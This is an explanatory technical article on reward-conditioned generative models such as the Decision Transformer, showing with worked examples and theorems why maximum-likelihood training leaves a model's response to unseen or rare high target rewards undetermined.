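# Why maximum-likelihood training does not determine what a model does when asked for rewards absent from its data

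## What does it mean to train a model on rewards and then ask for a high one?

Reward conditioning is a machine-learning technique for getting good outputs from a model that has only learned to imitate. A developer gathers examples of something (games, sentences, designs for a molecule), scores each one by how good it was, and trains a model to produce the sort of example that goes with a given score. To use the model, the developer enters a high score. The procedure never searches for a best example or pushes the model towards higher scores. The developer hopes that a model trained on examples with scores of 2, 5 and 9 will produce something that deserves a 9 when given a 9 as input. Many users would also like to ask for a score higher than any in the data, such as 15.

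The technique comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions that earn reward. Its best-known version, the Decision Transformer of 2021, plays video games and controls simulated robots. But maximum-likelihood training fails to determine what a model does when asked for an unseen reward even in a simpler case, where the data are only pairs of numbers and there are no actions.

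### The basic concepts

Suppose each example is a number x drawn from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its true reward is x. The data pair each x with a recorded reward r, which is x plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, as if an unreliable judge had scored the example. If a developer collects 1,000 such pairs, the highest r will be about 3.6.

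A generative model produces new examples that resemble its training data. A model trained on the x values alone generates random numbers that follow roughly the same bell curve as those values. A language model is a generative model that produces text instead of numbers.

A conditional distribution describes how one quantity varies when another has a known value. For example, adults who wear very large shoes are taller on average than adults in general, and their heights vary less. Across all 1,000 pairs, x centres on 0, but among pairs whose recorded reward is close to 2, it centres on about 1.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.45. The centre is below 2 because a high recorded reward is usually due in part to lucky noise. In general, the centre for a recorded reward r is 0.8r. A reward-conditioned model, written q(x | r), is a generative model of the distribution of x given r. It takes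 a value of r as input and generates an x. The value of r that a user supplies is the target reward.

Maximum-likelihood training, the standard way to fit such a model, chooses the model that gives the training examples the highest probability. If a coin lands heads in seven of ten tosses, a model that puts the chance of heads at 0.5 gives that sequence a probability of just under one in a thousand. Putting the chance at 0.7 more than doubles that probability, and no other value does better. In practice, the software minimises the average negative logarithm of the training examples' probabilities, which is equivalent. For a reward-conditioned model, the training loss is therefore the average of −log q(x | r) over the recorded pairs.

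The support of a distribution is the set of values to which it gives positive probability. The support of an ordinary die roll is the numbers 1 to 6, so 7 lies outside it. The support of a finite dataset is the set of values that occur in it, which here means 1,000 particular values of r. A target of 2 may be missing if no pair has exactly that score, but it will have close neighbours on both sides. A target of 8 has nothing above it, and its nearest neighbour below is 3.6. The unseen rewards that cause trouble are usually like 8, higher than any in the data.

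Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one function over others that fit the data equally well. For example, the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) lie on both the line y = x and the curve y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). At x = 4, the line gives 4 and the curve gives 10. Subtracting the product instead of adding it gives another curve through the same points, with a value of −2 at x = 4. A method that can only fit straight lines will return 4 because of that restriction, since all three functions fit the points exactly.

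### From labels to commands

The procedure is to collect examples, label each with its recorded reward, train the model to predict the example from the label, and then supply a high label. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with an environment small enough to write out by hand. From the starting state, an agent (the program that picks the actions) can take action a1, which gives a reward of 2 and leads to a state where the only action gives a reward of −1. It can instead take action a2, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

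Recording every possible run and labeling each stretch of it with its length and return (the sum of its rewards) produces a lookup table. For the start state, the table lists a1 for a return of 2 in one step, a2 for a return of 1 in one step, and a1 for a return of 1 over two steps. When several actions have led to the same return, the table gives the probability of each action, which is the share of recorded stretches with that starting state, return and length that began with that action.

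The table gives no answer for a return of 3 in one step, because no recorded stretch has it and the share is zero divided by zero. Srivastava and colleagues expected such gaps to be common when experience is limited or states vary continuously. They therefore replaced the table with a neural network, trained on the same labelled stretches, that can produce an action for any command. In their example, an agent that has hit a ball a few times and seen the resulting speeds should be able to work out that a faster ball needs a harder hit. A person could reasonably infer this, but whether a network does depends on its inductive bias, since the recorded hits are equally compatible with other rules for untried speeds.

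### The Decision Transformer

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) recast the procedure as a kind of language modelling. They used a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT, to predict each item of a sequence from the items before it. The sequence is a record of behaviour in which each time step contributes a return-to-go, a state and an action, in that order. The return-to-go is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. They used this sum instead of the reward at each step because the choice of action should depend on the reward still to come, not on reward already received.

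During training, the software computes the return-to-go from the rest of the recorded episode. The network reads the last K steps, or 3K items (K was 20 for most of the simulated-robot tasks and 30 or 50 for the Atari games), and learns to predict the actions. Chen and colleagues found that also predicting the states and returns did not improve performance. For games with a fixed set of moves, their loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded move. For continuous actions they used squared error, which is also maximum likelihood if one assumes that actions follow a bell curve of fixed width centered on the prediction.

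When the model is used, the episode has not happened yet, so there is no return to compute, and the user supplies a target instead. After each action, the software subtracts the reward received from the target and feeds in the remainder. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) uses separate symbols for the return in the dataset and the return the user requests. This is sensible because the two occupy the same slot in the sequence, but only the first describes an episode that took place.

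In this example, an episode has three steps with rewards of 1, 0 and 2, and its return of 3 is the highest in the training data. The table compares the return slot when this episode is used for training with the return slot when a user asks for a return of 8 and the steps yield the same rewards.

| Step | Return-to-go in training | Remaining target, starting from 8 | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|
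| 1 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 2 |

The request stays outside the range of the data even after the subtraction. At the last step the model's input is 7, which no training sequence contained, and the episode ends 5 short of the request.

Chen and colleagues tried one way of keeping requests realistic. In a toy problem, they trained a model on 1,000 random walks through a graph of 20 nodes, then used it to find the shortest path. They let the model generate its own return-to-go and multiplied its probabilities by a factor that favours short paths, so the requested return always had some probability under the model. In their other experiments, they set the targets by hand for simplicity.

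### Where the idea came from

In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, whose drafts go back to December 2017, Schmidhuber (2019) presented his method as a reversal of standard reinforcement learning, which predicts rewards. His method takes rewards as inputs, in commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time", and maps them to actions. He wanted the system to extrapolate beyond its past results to "even more reward within even less time", and one of his suggested targets is twice the highest total so far. Srivastava and colleagues, in the practical companion paper, were more careful. To make the agent explore, they picked targets at random between the average return of its best episodes and one standard deviation above that average.

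Kumar, Peng and Levine developed nearly the same algorithm at the same time in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019), but they were motivated by the supply of data, since imitation normally requires an expert. They noticed that a mediocre run perfectly demonstrates how to get a mediocre return, so a developer who labels each run with its return can train on all of them. They also note that training covers only the target values that occur in the data. In their closing discussion, they acknowledge that the resulting policies (rules for choosing actions) will sometimes generalise successfully to larger targets and sometimes not.

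In 2019 that concession was less damaging than it looks, because these methods mostly ran in a loop. The agent acted on an ambitious command, and the attempt joined the dataset labelled with the return it had actually earned. A bad response to an unseen target produced one poor episode, which then became a correctly labelled example of a different return. Kumar and colleagues had also tried fixed datasets as a side experiment, but the Decision Transformer works entirely offline. It keeps the labelling but learns from a fixed log of past behaviour and collects no new episodes that could correct a bad response.

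Later work has continued to use and extend the method. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, gave the family its usual name and a general form, which is to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions given state and return, then plug in a target return when acting. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a chapter on the Decision Transformer and its variants. According to Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, the common practice of fine-tuning language models on their own high-reward outputs rests on the same principle, with "success" as the condition. The robot-control model in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) takes as input a two-valued indicator of advantage, a measure of how much better an action is than the policy's average in that situation.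 Conditioning on a yes-or-no label is safer than conditioning on a number, because "yes" appears in the training data as long as the data contains some successes.

### Why users ask for more than the data contains

*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tells beginners to set the reward input to the maximum when using the model. That maximum could mean the best return in the training log or the best return possible in the task, and these can be far apart. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) explains why the gap matters in practice. In areas such as healthcare, education and driving, trial and error is expensive or dangerous, so developers train on logs of what people or earlier systems did, and the best return in such a log is "often far below the desired expert returns". Someone who wanted only to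 match the best of the log could discard the weaker runs and imitate the rest. Chen and colleagues tested this method and found it hard to beat when data was plentiful.

In their own experiments, they often set targets higher than the returns in the data. Some of their simulated-robot data came from a policy that scores about a third as well as an expert, yet they based the target on expert performance for most of these tasks. For two of the four Atari games, Qbert and Seaquest, they set the target at roughly five times the highest return in the dataset. They note that there may be more principled ways to choose the target. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with $Q$-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) more bluntly describes the Decision Transformer's target as arbitrarily selected.

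There is little theoretical reason to trust the method when the target is absent from the data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that it can find a near-optimal policy, but their proof assumes, among other things, that the target return has nonzero probability in the data. The only other evidence comes from experiments, in which models given an unseen target have sometimes exceeded the returns in their data and sometimes collapsed.

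In the running example, a user has 1,000 pairs with a best recorded reward of 3.6, wants a higher one, and enters r = 8. The model will return a number, as it does for any input. If it continues the pattern in which x centres on 0.8r, it will return a number around 6.4. If it treats 8 like the highest reward it trained on, the number will be nearer 2.9. It could also return −5. What, if anything, determines which of these the user gets?

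## Why does the training loss say nothing about rewards absent from the data?

The training loss does not determine which number the user gets. Its formula contains only the rewards that occur in the dataset, so a model's response to any other reward can change while the loss stays the same.

### The derivation

For n recorded pairs (x₁, r₁), …, (xₙ, rₙ), the loss of a model q is

L(q) = −(1/n) × [log q(x₁ | r₁) + log q(x₂ | r₂) + … + log q(xₙ | rₙ)].

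Several pairs may have the same reward, so it helps to group them. Let S be the set of rewards that occur in the data, let w(r) be the share of pairs with reward r, and let ℓ(r) be the average of −log q(x | r) over those pairs. Then

L(q) = the sum, over every r in S, of w(r) × ℓ(r).

ℓ(r) depends only on the model's distribution at r, and the sum has no term for any reward outside S. Let q be any model, and let q′ be a model that matches q at every reward in S but has arbitrary distributions at rewards outside S. Every term in the sum is the same for both models, so L(q′) = L(q). If q has the lowest possible loss, so does q′. This holds for a dataset of any size, whatever examples it contains.

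Suppose a dataset has four pairs. Example a appears twice with reward 1, and example b appears once with reward 1 and once with reward 2. The loss is

L(q) = −¼ × [2 log q(a | 1) + log q(b | 1) + log q(b | 2)].

The loss is lowest, at about 0.48 (with natural logarithms), when q(a | 1) is 2/3, q(b | 1) is 1/3 and q(b | 2) is 1. A user who asks for a reward of 3 might always get a, always get b, or get each half the time. The loss is still about 0.48 in all three cases because the formula doesn't include q(a | 3) or q(b | 3).

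The loss for policies has the same structure. The sum that Brandfonbrener and colleagues write out contains only the returns that the recorded episodes earned. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) also concludes that a target far above every recorded return requires the model to extrapolate, and that the training objective does not constrain how it responds.

### Three models with the same loss

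In the running example, the highest recorded reward among the 1,000 pairs is 3.6. Consider three models that each generate x from a bell curve with variance 0.2. Up to r = 3.6 they are identical, with a mean of 0.8r. They differ only above that point:

- Model A continues with a mean of 0.8r.
- Model B turns around, with a mean of 0.8(7.2 − r).
- Model C stays level, with a mean of 2.88.

| Target reward | Mean of A | Mean of B | Mean of C |
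|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3.6 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.76 | 2.88 |
| 8 | 6.4 | −0.64 | 2.88 |

The true reward of an example is x itself, so the table also gives the average true reward that each model earns. All three have a training loss of about 0.61, and the three values agree to the last decimal place because the software computes them from identical probabilities. Yet when the user asks for 8, A earns 6.4 on average and B earns −0.64. A user of B would do better to ignore the reward input and draw x at random from the original bell curve, which earns 0 on average. Asking B for more makes things worse still, since its mean at r = 10 is −2.24. (A falls short of 8 because of the noise in the recorded rewards, which is a separate problem.)

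The loss does not penalize Model B for looking contrived. Developers could use a rule like Model C's on purpose. Nguyen and colleagues discuss replacing any out-of-range target with a fixed value near the highest return in the dataset. They found that no single value worked best everywhere. For one simulated walking robot, 0.8 times the highest recorded return gave the best results on one dataset, and the highest return itself did on two others. They also point out that such a rule prevents the model from going beyond its data even where it could have done so successfully.

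### Would unlimited data help?

One might suspect that the problem is just a shortage of data. With unlimited data, the average loss over the recorded pairs becomes an average over the whole distribution that produces them:

L(q) = the average, over r, of [H(r) + D(r)].

Here H(r) measures how unpredictable x is when r is known, and no model can reduce it. D(r) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of x given r and the model's version of it, which is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. The average weights each reward by its probability, so a set of rewards with total probability zero contributes nothing, however large D(r) is there. A model that minimizes the loss therefore matches the true conditional distribution except possibly on a set of rewards with probability zero.

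Probability theory also leaves a conditional distribution undetermined on rewards with probability zero. Two versions that differ only on such rewards are equally valid. If a judge never gives a score above 5, any distribution of examples "given a score of 8" is valid, so a model that produces strange examples when asked for an 8 has not failed to learn a fact about the data.

The running example is different in this respect, because normal noise has no upper limit. About one pair in 2.4 trillion would have a recorded reward above 8, so unlimited data would eventually favour A. Whether rare but possible rewards help with a realistic amount of data is a separate question. The developer's 1,000 pairs don't include a reward of 8.

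Strictly speaking, the training loss does not determine the response at r = 2 either, because any single reward has probability zero when rewards vary continuously. But if the developer assumes that the response changes gradually with r, the data on both sides of 2 restrict the response there to a narrow range. The same assumption does not settle the response at 8, because A, B and C all change gradually and have no jump at 3.6. A stricter smoothness requirement would rule out B and C, which have a corner at 3.6, but it would still not settle the response at 8. Adding any multiple of exp(−1/(r − 3.6)) to A's mean above 3.6, and nothing below, gives a curve with derivatives of every order that fits the data exactly as well as A. Depending on the multiple, this curve can take any value at r = 8.

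### The formula for the policy becomes 0/0

For policies, Bayes' rule turns the conditional distribution into a formula in which the gap is visible. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of action a, given a target return R, as

[f(R | x, a) / f(R | x)] × β(a | x).

Here x is the agent's situation, including what has happened so far, and the behaviour policy β is whatever policy produced the data. The density f(R | x) describes how often episodes that pass through x end with return R, and f(R | x, a) describes the same for episodes in which the agent then took action a. The fraction raises the probability of actions that lead to R more often than usual.

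Suppose the behaviour policy goes left 80% of the time and right 20%. A return of 10 follows 5% of the left turns and 40% of the right turns, so 12% of all episodes have a return of 10. If the user asks for 10, the formula gives right a probability of (0.40/0.12) × 0.20, or about 0.67, and left about 0.33. Conditioning on a high return has shifted the policy from mostly left to mostly right, as intended.

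Now suppose the user asks for 20, which no episode earned. The denominator f(R | x) is an average of f(R | x, a) over the actions, weighted by how often the behaviour policy takes them. None of these terms can be negative, so if the average is zero, each term is zero and the fraction is 0/0 for both left and right.

An undefined probability differs from a probability of 0. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with their small constant set to 0.01, one action always pays 0.99 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. If the user asks for a return of 1, the formula gives the first action a probability of 0 because it never pays exactly 1, so the policy always chooses the second. That is a poor choice, but the formula determines it. If the second action never paid 1 either, the formula would not determine which action to choose for that return.

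Giving a return of 20 a tiny probability and letting it shrink to zero doesn't give the formula a unique answer either. The formula gives left 80% if that probability is the same after left and right, but gives right 80% if it is 16 times as high after right. Either ratio can stay fixed as the probabilities shrink, and a dataset with no returns of 20 is compatible with both.

Theorists handle this problem by excluding requests for rewards absent from the data, which is reasonable when proving a theorem. Wachi and colleagues note that the formula can be ill-defined, including when f(R | x) is zero, and require it to hold only where it is well defined. Their theorem about the gap between target and actual returns assumes that the target has positive density at the start of an episode. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*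 (2025) also writes the policy as a ratio, and its proof first establishes that the commands it considers lie in the support of the denominator.

The denominator also depends on the state, so it can be zero even for a return that occurs elsewhere in the dataset. For example, a dataset may contain many episodes with a return of 10, none of which began with a certain mistake. After that mistake, a target of 10 leads to 0/0. This is why Brandfonbrener and colleagues, when they bound the harm from imperfect training, require the target to have positive probability in every state, not only at the start.

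### But networks share parameters across rewards

A neural network computes the distributions for all rewards with the same parameters, so a training step that improves the fit at r = 3 will usually change the output at r = 8 as well. One may therefore object that no real training run can change the distribution at unseen rewards and leave the others alone, as the derivation did.

The objection is correct for a narrow enough family of models. Suppose the mean must have the form w × r, where w is the only adjustable parameter. The 1,000 pairs put w close to 0.8, so the mean at r = 8 is 6.4, give or take about 0.1. But the restriction to this form determines the answer, as with the straight line through three points. The likelihood alone would not rule out B and C, since they fit the pairs just as well.

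A slightly larger family shows how quickly the freedom returns. Let the mean be

w × r + v × max(0, r − 3.6).

The second term is a rectified linear unit, a standard building block of neural networks that outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. With w = 0.8, the family gives model A when v = 0, B when v = −1.6 and C when v = −0.8. For all 1,000 pairs, max(0, r − 3.6) is zero, so v doesn't affect the loss. The optimiser updates v using the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with v, and this is zero throughout training.

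The final value of v then depends on the optimiser. Plain gradient descent leaves v at its initial value. If the developer drew that value from a standard normal distribution, the mean at r = 8 is 6.4 + 4.4v, which could easily be 2 or 11. Many optimisers also apply weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. This moves v towards 0 and so produces model A, which is what the user wants, but for a reason unrelated to rewards. In a real network, the threshold is adjustable too and thousands of units interact, so one cannot work out the answer this way.

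Wachi and colleagues write the training objective of a Decision Transformer as the average negative log-probability of the recorded actions plus a penalty on the parameters. The penalty represents the inductive biases of the optimisation. If two parameter settings give the recorded actions the same probabilities, the first term is equal for both and only the penalty can differ.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues argue that shared parameters can let a policy learn about high returns from low-return episodes if the class of policies is small and sufficiently structured. This may explain why the method sometimes works. However, their bound on the policy's shortfall has the probability of the target in its denominator, so the bound grows without limit as that probability goes to zero.

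Even when a model uses the same parameters for every input, the loss can leave its behavior on unseen inputs undetermined. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. They then gave it beginnings that never occur in such strings, such as "abaa", and checked whether it still finished with equal numbers of a's and b's. It did so 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs, while an untrained network never did. They also trained two models with an additional loss term, using helpful data for one and poisoned data for the other. All three models reached the same minimal loss on test data, but their success rates on these beginnings differed widely.

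A string prefix with probability zero plays the same role here as an unseen reward. The 43.7% shows that ordinary training produces some orderly extrapolation, which Reizinger and colleagues credit to inductive biases. The other two models show that a model with the same test loss can behave much better or much worse. Those two models needed extra data to reach these extremes, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training would often produce either one.

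### A reward token that never occurs

Parameter sharing helps least when each reward has its own parameters. Language models process text as tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an input embedding, which is a row of numbers in a table, and the network takes those numbers as input. A developer could round the recorded rewards to whole numbers and give each number its own token. In the running example, the training data would then contain the token for 4 but not the token for 8.

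The software looks up a row only when its token occurs in the input. *AF-Muon* (2026), a paper on an optimiser, shows that the lookup contributes nothing to the gradient of any other row. The row for 8 therefore gets a gradient of exactly zero from the lookup at every step. If the model uses a separate table for its outputs, only weight decay can change the row, as *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains for under-trained tokens.

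Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* that weight decay multiplies the row by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. Over a long run, the row keeps its direction but loses almost all of its length. They checked this on OLMoE-1B-7B, a language model with a public training corpus. The model had 251 rows of near-zero length, and none of their tokens occurred in a 364-million-token sample of the corpus. Of these rows, 250 had lengths between 3.23 and 3.50 trillionths, about what the formula predicts for a row that never received a gradient. Every token that did occur in the sample had a row length between 0.11 and 0.60. The tokens were not rewards, but the same arithmetic applies to a reward token that is absent from the training data.

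Without weight decay, the response to 8 depends on the row's random initial values. Two runs with different initial values can have the same loss but produce different responses. In the simplest model, a table with one mean per token, a row that starts at 0 produces values of x around 0, and a row that starts at −5 produces values around −5. With enough weight decay, the row shrinks to nearly zero, but the rest of the network has not been trained to handle such a row.

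If the developer instead supplies the reward as a number, the network multiplies 8 by parameters it learned from the other rewards. With tokens, nothing in the table indicates that 8 is greater than 4, or even that both are numbers. The data and the form of the loss are the same in both designs.

Some models use one table for both input and output, which is called tying. The gradient for the token for 8 is then no longer zero, because each time the model predicts a token, training raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of the others, including 8. *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models* (2026) describes how an item that never occurs as an input still gets updates through its role as an output, and proves that under additional conditions the model can then make good predictions from it. In that setting, though, the unseen inputs are still possible outputs during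 training, so the data can carry information about them. A reward token that occurs nowhere in the data is never the correct output, so training only lowers its score, which doesn't indicate which examples deserve an 8.

### Three meanings of "no right answer"

The claim that a request for an unseen reward has no right answer can mean three different things. Suppose a machine has two dials that each go from 0 to 9, and the reward is the sum of their settings. The log contains only settings with both dials at 4 or below, so the highest recorded reward is 8.

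**The data do not define an answer.** The log contains no settings that earned a reward of 12, so it does not define the distribution of settings given that reward. The machine may have settings that earn 12, but the log is equally compatible with a different machine whose reward drops sharply when either dial passes 4. Likewise, under the process behind the running example, x centres on 6.4 at r = 8. But the 1,000 pairs would almost certainly look the same if the judge also entered an 8 by mistake once in a million examples, whatever the x. Nearly all recorded 8s would then be mistakes, and x at r = 8 would centre on 0.

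**The data don't determine how often to return each correct answer.** Someone who knows that the reward is the sum can list seven settings that earn 12, from (3, 9) to (9, 3), but the log gives no reason to return (6, 6) every time or to return all seven equally often. A user who only wants a reward of 12 can use any of them. A researcher who wants to know what a typical setting with that reward looks like needs their relative frequencies, which the log doesn't contain. The rule is enough for the user, but it has to come from somewhere other than the likelihood of the recorded settings.

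**No example can earn the reward.** If the user asks for 20, no setting can earn it, because the maximum is 18. The same is true of some targets in the decision problems that Brandfonbrener and colleagues and Wachi and colleagues analyse. Each step there gives a reward between 0 and 1, so an episode of H steps cannot reach a target above H. Neither more data nor a better model can change this, but the trained model will still produce a setting. The user may have wanted the best available setting, (9, 9), but that is a different request from asking for exactly 20. Scoring the model by the distance between its reward and the target will always give an error of at least 2, while scoring it by the reward earned can still distinguish (9, 9) from (0, 0).

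## Does it help if high rewards are rare rather than absent?

A rare reward, such as 8 in the running example, has a right answer that a model would learn with enough data, but that can take far more data than anyone could collect. With less data, the training loss depends so little on the rare rewards that a model can get them badly wrong while barely increasing the loss.

### Conditioning as a form of search

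*Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Zack M. Davis, 2024) discusses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a neural network misclassify them. In an April 2024 comment on it, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes remarked that nobody would expect such trouble from a model that only produces more samples like its training data. The exception, he said, is when a user demands a sample from an extremely unlikely part of the distribution, such as the runs with a very high reward, because sampling is then in theory equivalent to optimisation.

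Suppose all 100 settings of the machine with two dials are equally likely. Three of them, (8, 9), (9, 8) and (9, 9), earn at least 17, and only (9, 9) earns 18. Someone who could sample from the true distribution of settings given a reward of 18 would get the best setting every time, without searching.

The commenter tailcalled doubted that the equivalence holds for a trained model. The loss does not constrain what the model does when a user conditions on something outside the training distribution, so he thought the user would mainly be relying on the architecture happening to generalise well.

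Byrnes answered with a video game that involves pressing buttons for 20 minutes. Suppose random pressing gets past the first boss once in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) runs, and a developer records a million random runs. The chance that any of them gets past the boss is about 10⁶ × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁹⁴. Recording a trillion runs would only raise it to 10⁻⁸⁸. Byrnes then asked whether a run that gets past the boss is "out of distribution". Such a run is within the support of the process that generates the runs but almost certainly outside the support of the dataset, so either answer is defensible.

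He concluded that strong optimisation through conditioning works in theory, if one could learn the whole distribution, but fails in practice. But tailcalled thought it also failed in theory. Proofs that a fitted model is close to the truth at some point usually rely on having many data points nearby to constrain the model. An exponentially small part of the distribution has an exponentially small effect on the loss, so a nearly optimal loss gives almost no information about how well the model fits that part. He suggested that they disagreed only about whether "theory" may assume that the model has already learned the distribution.

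That seems right. Byrnes's claim is about the true conditional distribution, and tailcalled's is about the model's approximation of it. Neither would expect a model trained on those million runs to beat the boss on request, unless its inductive bias happened to supply the missing skill.

### How much error a low average loss allows

The argument that tailcalled made in words has a short quantitative version. Let e be the model's excess loss, which is the amount by which its average loss over the whole distribution exceeds the lowest possible value. This equals the average of D(r), the KL divergence at reward r. Now take any set of rewards with total probability d. Splitting the average into two parts gives

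e = d × (average D inside the set) + (1 − d) × (average D outside the set).

The second part cannot be negative, so the average error inside the set is at most e/d.

Suppose a model has an excess loss e of 0.01 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural), and the rewards of interest have a total probability d of one in a million. The bound on the model's error for those rewards is then e/d = 0.01/10⁻⁶, or 10,000 nats. A model with an error that large could make the correct examples too improbable by a factor of about 10⁴³⁴³, so the bound guarantees nothing of practical use. No proof could give a tighter bound from e and d alone, because a model that is perfect for all other rewards and has an error of exactly e/d for these would have the same excess loss.

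Guaranteeing an average error below 0.1 nats on those rewards would require an excess loss below 10⁻⁷. A developer could hardly check this, because a test set of 100,000 random pairs has a 90% chance of containing none with those rewards. The test loss would then not depend on how the model responds to them.

The running example shows how fast the penalty for a mistake disappears. Model B matched the true mean of 0.8r up to r = 3.6 and then reversed direction. The table compares it with two models that reverse later, at 5 and at 6. It lists each model's excess loss over the whole distribution, as if the developer had unlimited data. The correct mean at r = 8 is 6.4.

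| Turning point | Share of pairs above it | Excess loss (nats) | Mean at r = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 1 in 1,560 | 0.0007 | −0.64 |
| 5 | 1 in 260,000 | 0.0000025 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1 in 25 million | 0.00000002 | 3.2 |

All three models are far off at r = 8. For the third, a developer would need about 25 million pairs to expect even one above the turning point.

This bound is a worst case, and a model can do much better. With 1,000 pairs, fitting a single slope typically leaves an excess loss of about 0.0005 nats. Rewards above 8 have a probability of about one in 2.4 trillion, so the bound on the average error there is 1.2 billion nats. For bell curves with a variance of 0.2, that allows a typical error of about 22,000 in the mean. The fitted line is off by only about 0.1 at r = 8, mainly because the model can fit only straight lines.

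Developers can increase rare high-reward examples' share of the loss by training on them more often. This only works if the dataset contains some, and repeating three examples a thousand times adds no new information about what earns a high reward.

### The coverage theorem

For policies, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove the main positive result. They start with unlimited data and a perfect fit, so that the policy is exactly the one that Bayes' rule gives. Episodes last H steps, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The theorem has three conditions:

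- From every starting state, the behaviour policy earns exactly the target return with probability at least α. This is the coverage condition.
- At every step, the current state and action determine the reward and the next state, except with probability at most ε.
- After each step, the target falls by the reward just received, as it does in the Decision Transformer.

If these hold, the policy's average return falls short of the average target by at most

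ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

If the environment is fully deterministic, ε is 0 and so is the shortfall, however small α is. A return that only one episode in a googol earns is then as good a target as a common one. This is a formal version of Byrnes's theoretical claim, and it also assumes that the model has learned the distribution perfectly.

With a little randomness, the guarantee depends on coverage, the share of episodes that earn the target. For episodes of 10 steps with ε = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 1.2 if 10% of episodes earn the target. If 1% do, the bound is 10.2, which is uninformative because the highest possible return is 10.

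Coverage ends up in the denominator because Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the target return. The proof adds a small allowance of ε for the chance that a step goes differently from usual, and the division magnifies that allowance by 1/α. In the simplest case that Brandfonbrener and colleagues give, the only action pays 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. A target of 1 has coverage ε, so ε/α is 1, and the policy earns ε on average when the user asked for 1. (Luck of this kind causes trouble even for well-covered rewards.)

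Their second theorem drops the perfect fit. Let L be the average KL divergence between the true and learned action distributions, over the states and returns in the data. Let C be a limit on how many times more often the ideal policy visits any state than the behaviour policy does. The trained policy then earns less than the ideal one by at most

(C/α) × H² × √(2L),

provided that the target has probability at least α in every state. The step that produces 1/α is the one behind the e/d bound. The proof limits the error at the target return by the error over all returns, divided by the target's share of them.

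For a one-step problem with C = 1, L = 0.01 and a coverage α of one in a million, the bound is about 141,000, although the reward cannot exceed 1. Applying the e/d bound before taking the square root tightens the bound to H² × √(2CL/α), which is about 141 here and still too large to be useful.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also show that their bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the dataset's size, leaving aside any error that arises because the model class cannot represent the right policy. To keep the same guarantee for a target that is ten times rarer, a developer would need 10,000 times as much data. They say it is unclear whether this dependence on dataset size can be improved, so the real requirement may be smaller.

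### Why the best returns are often so rare

Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic problem with only four states and two actions per state in which one-in-a-googol returns arise easily. After the good first action, the agent can earn rewards of 1 at a time, and after the bad one, only 0.5 at a time. But the behaviour policy is much less likely to collect the larger rewards. Its chance of a total return of k is proportional to 0.1ᵏ after the good first action and to 0.25ᵏ after the bad one.

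A return of 1 is therefore 2.5 times as likely after the bad action as after the good one, and a return of 3 is about 16 times as likely. Raising the target within this range makes the policy more likely to choose the bad action. Only a target above H/2 favours the good action, because the bad one cannot produce a return that high. The probability of such a return is at most 10⁻ᴴᐟ². With 20 steps, that is at most one episode in 10 billion. With 200 steps, it is at most one in a googol, the same odds as in Byrnes's game.

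Coverage also depends on how the developer defines the reward. Brandfonbrener and colleagues simulated a point moving on a plane in a random walk that drifted towards the top right. The goal was a region in the centre. They recorded 100 walks of 400 steps and scored them in three ways. The first gave 1 inside the goal and −1 in a surrounding ring, so a walk that reached the goal usually lost more in the ring than it gained. The second gave 1 inside the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the third also gave partial credit for being close.

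They trained two return-conditioned models for each reward, one of them a Decision Transformer. With the ring, neither learned to earn a positive return. The plain goal reward was also difficult, but less so, because any walk with a positive return must at least have visited the goal. With partial credit, the return-conditioned approach performed well, though worse than one method based on dynamic programming, which estimates the value of individual actions. There were only three training runs per setting, but the pattern fits the theory. The same behaviour policy produced the walks throughout, but the rewards differed in how often a useful route to the goal came with a high return.

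### Can other conditions replace coverage?

The coverage theorem's bound is infinite when rewards vary continuously, because the probability of earning exactly the target return is then zero, so α is zero. Wachi and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a positive density at the target. They also relax the second condition, so that rewards may vary within a small tolerance around their usual values. In exchange, they assume that the density is bounded and changes little between nearby returns, and that the model class can come close to the true policy.

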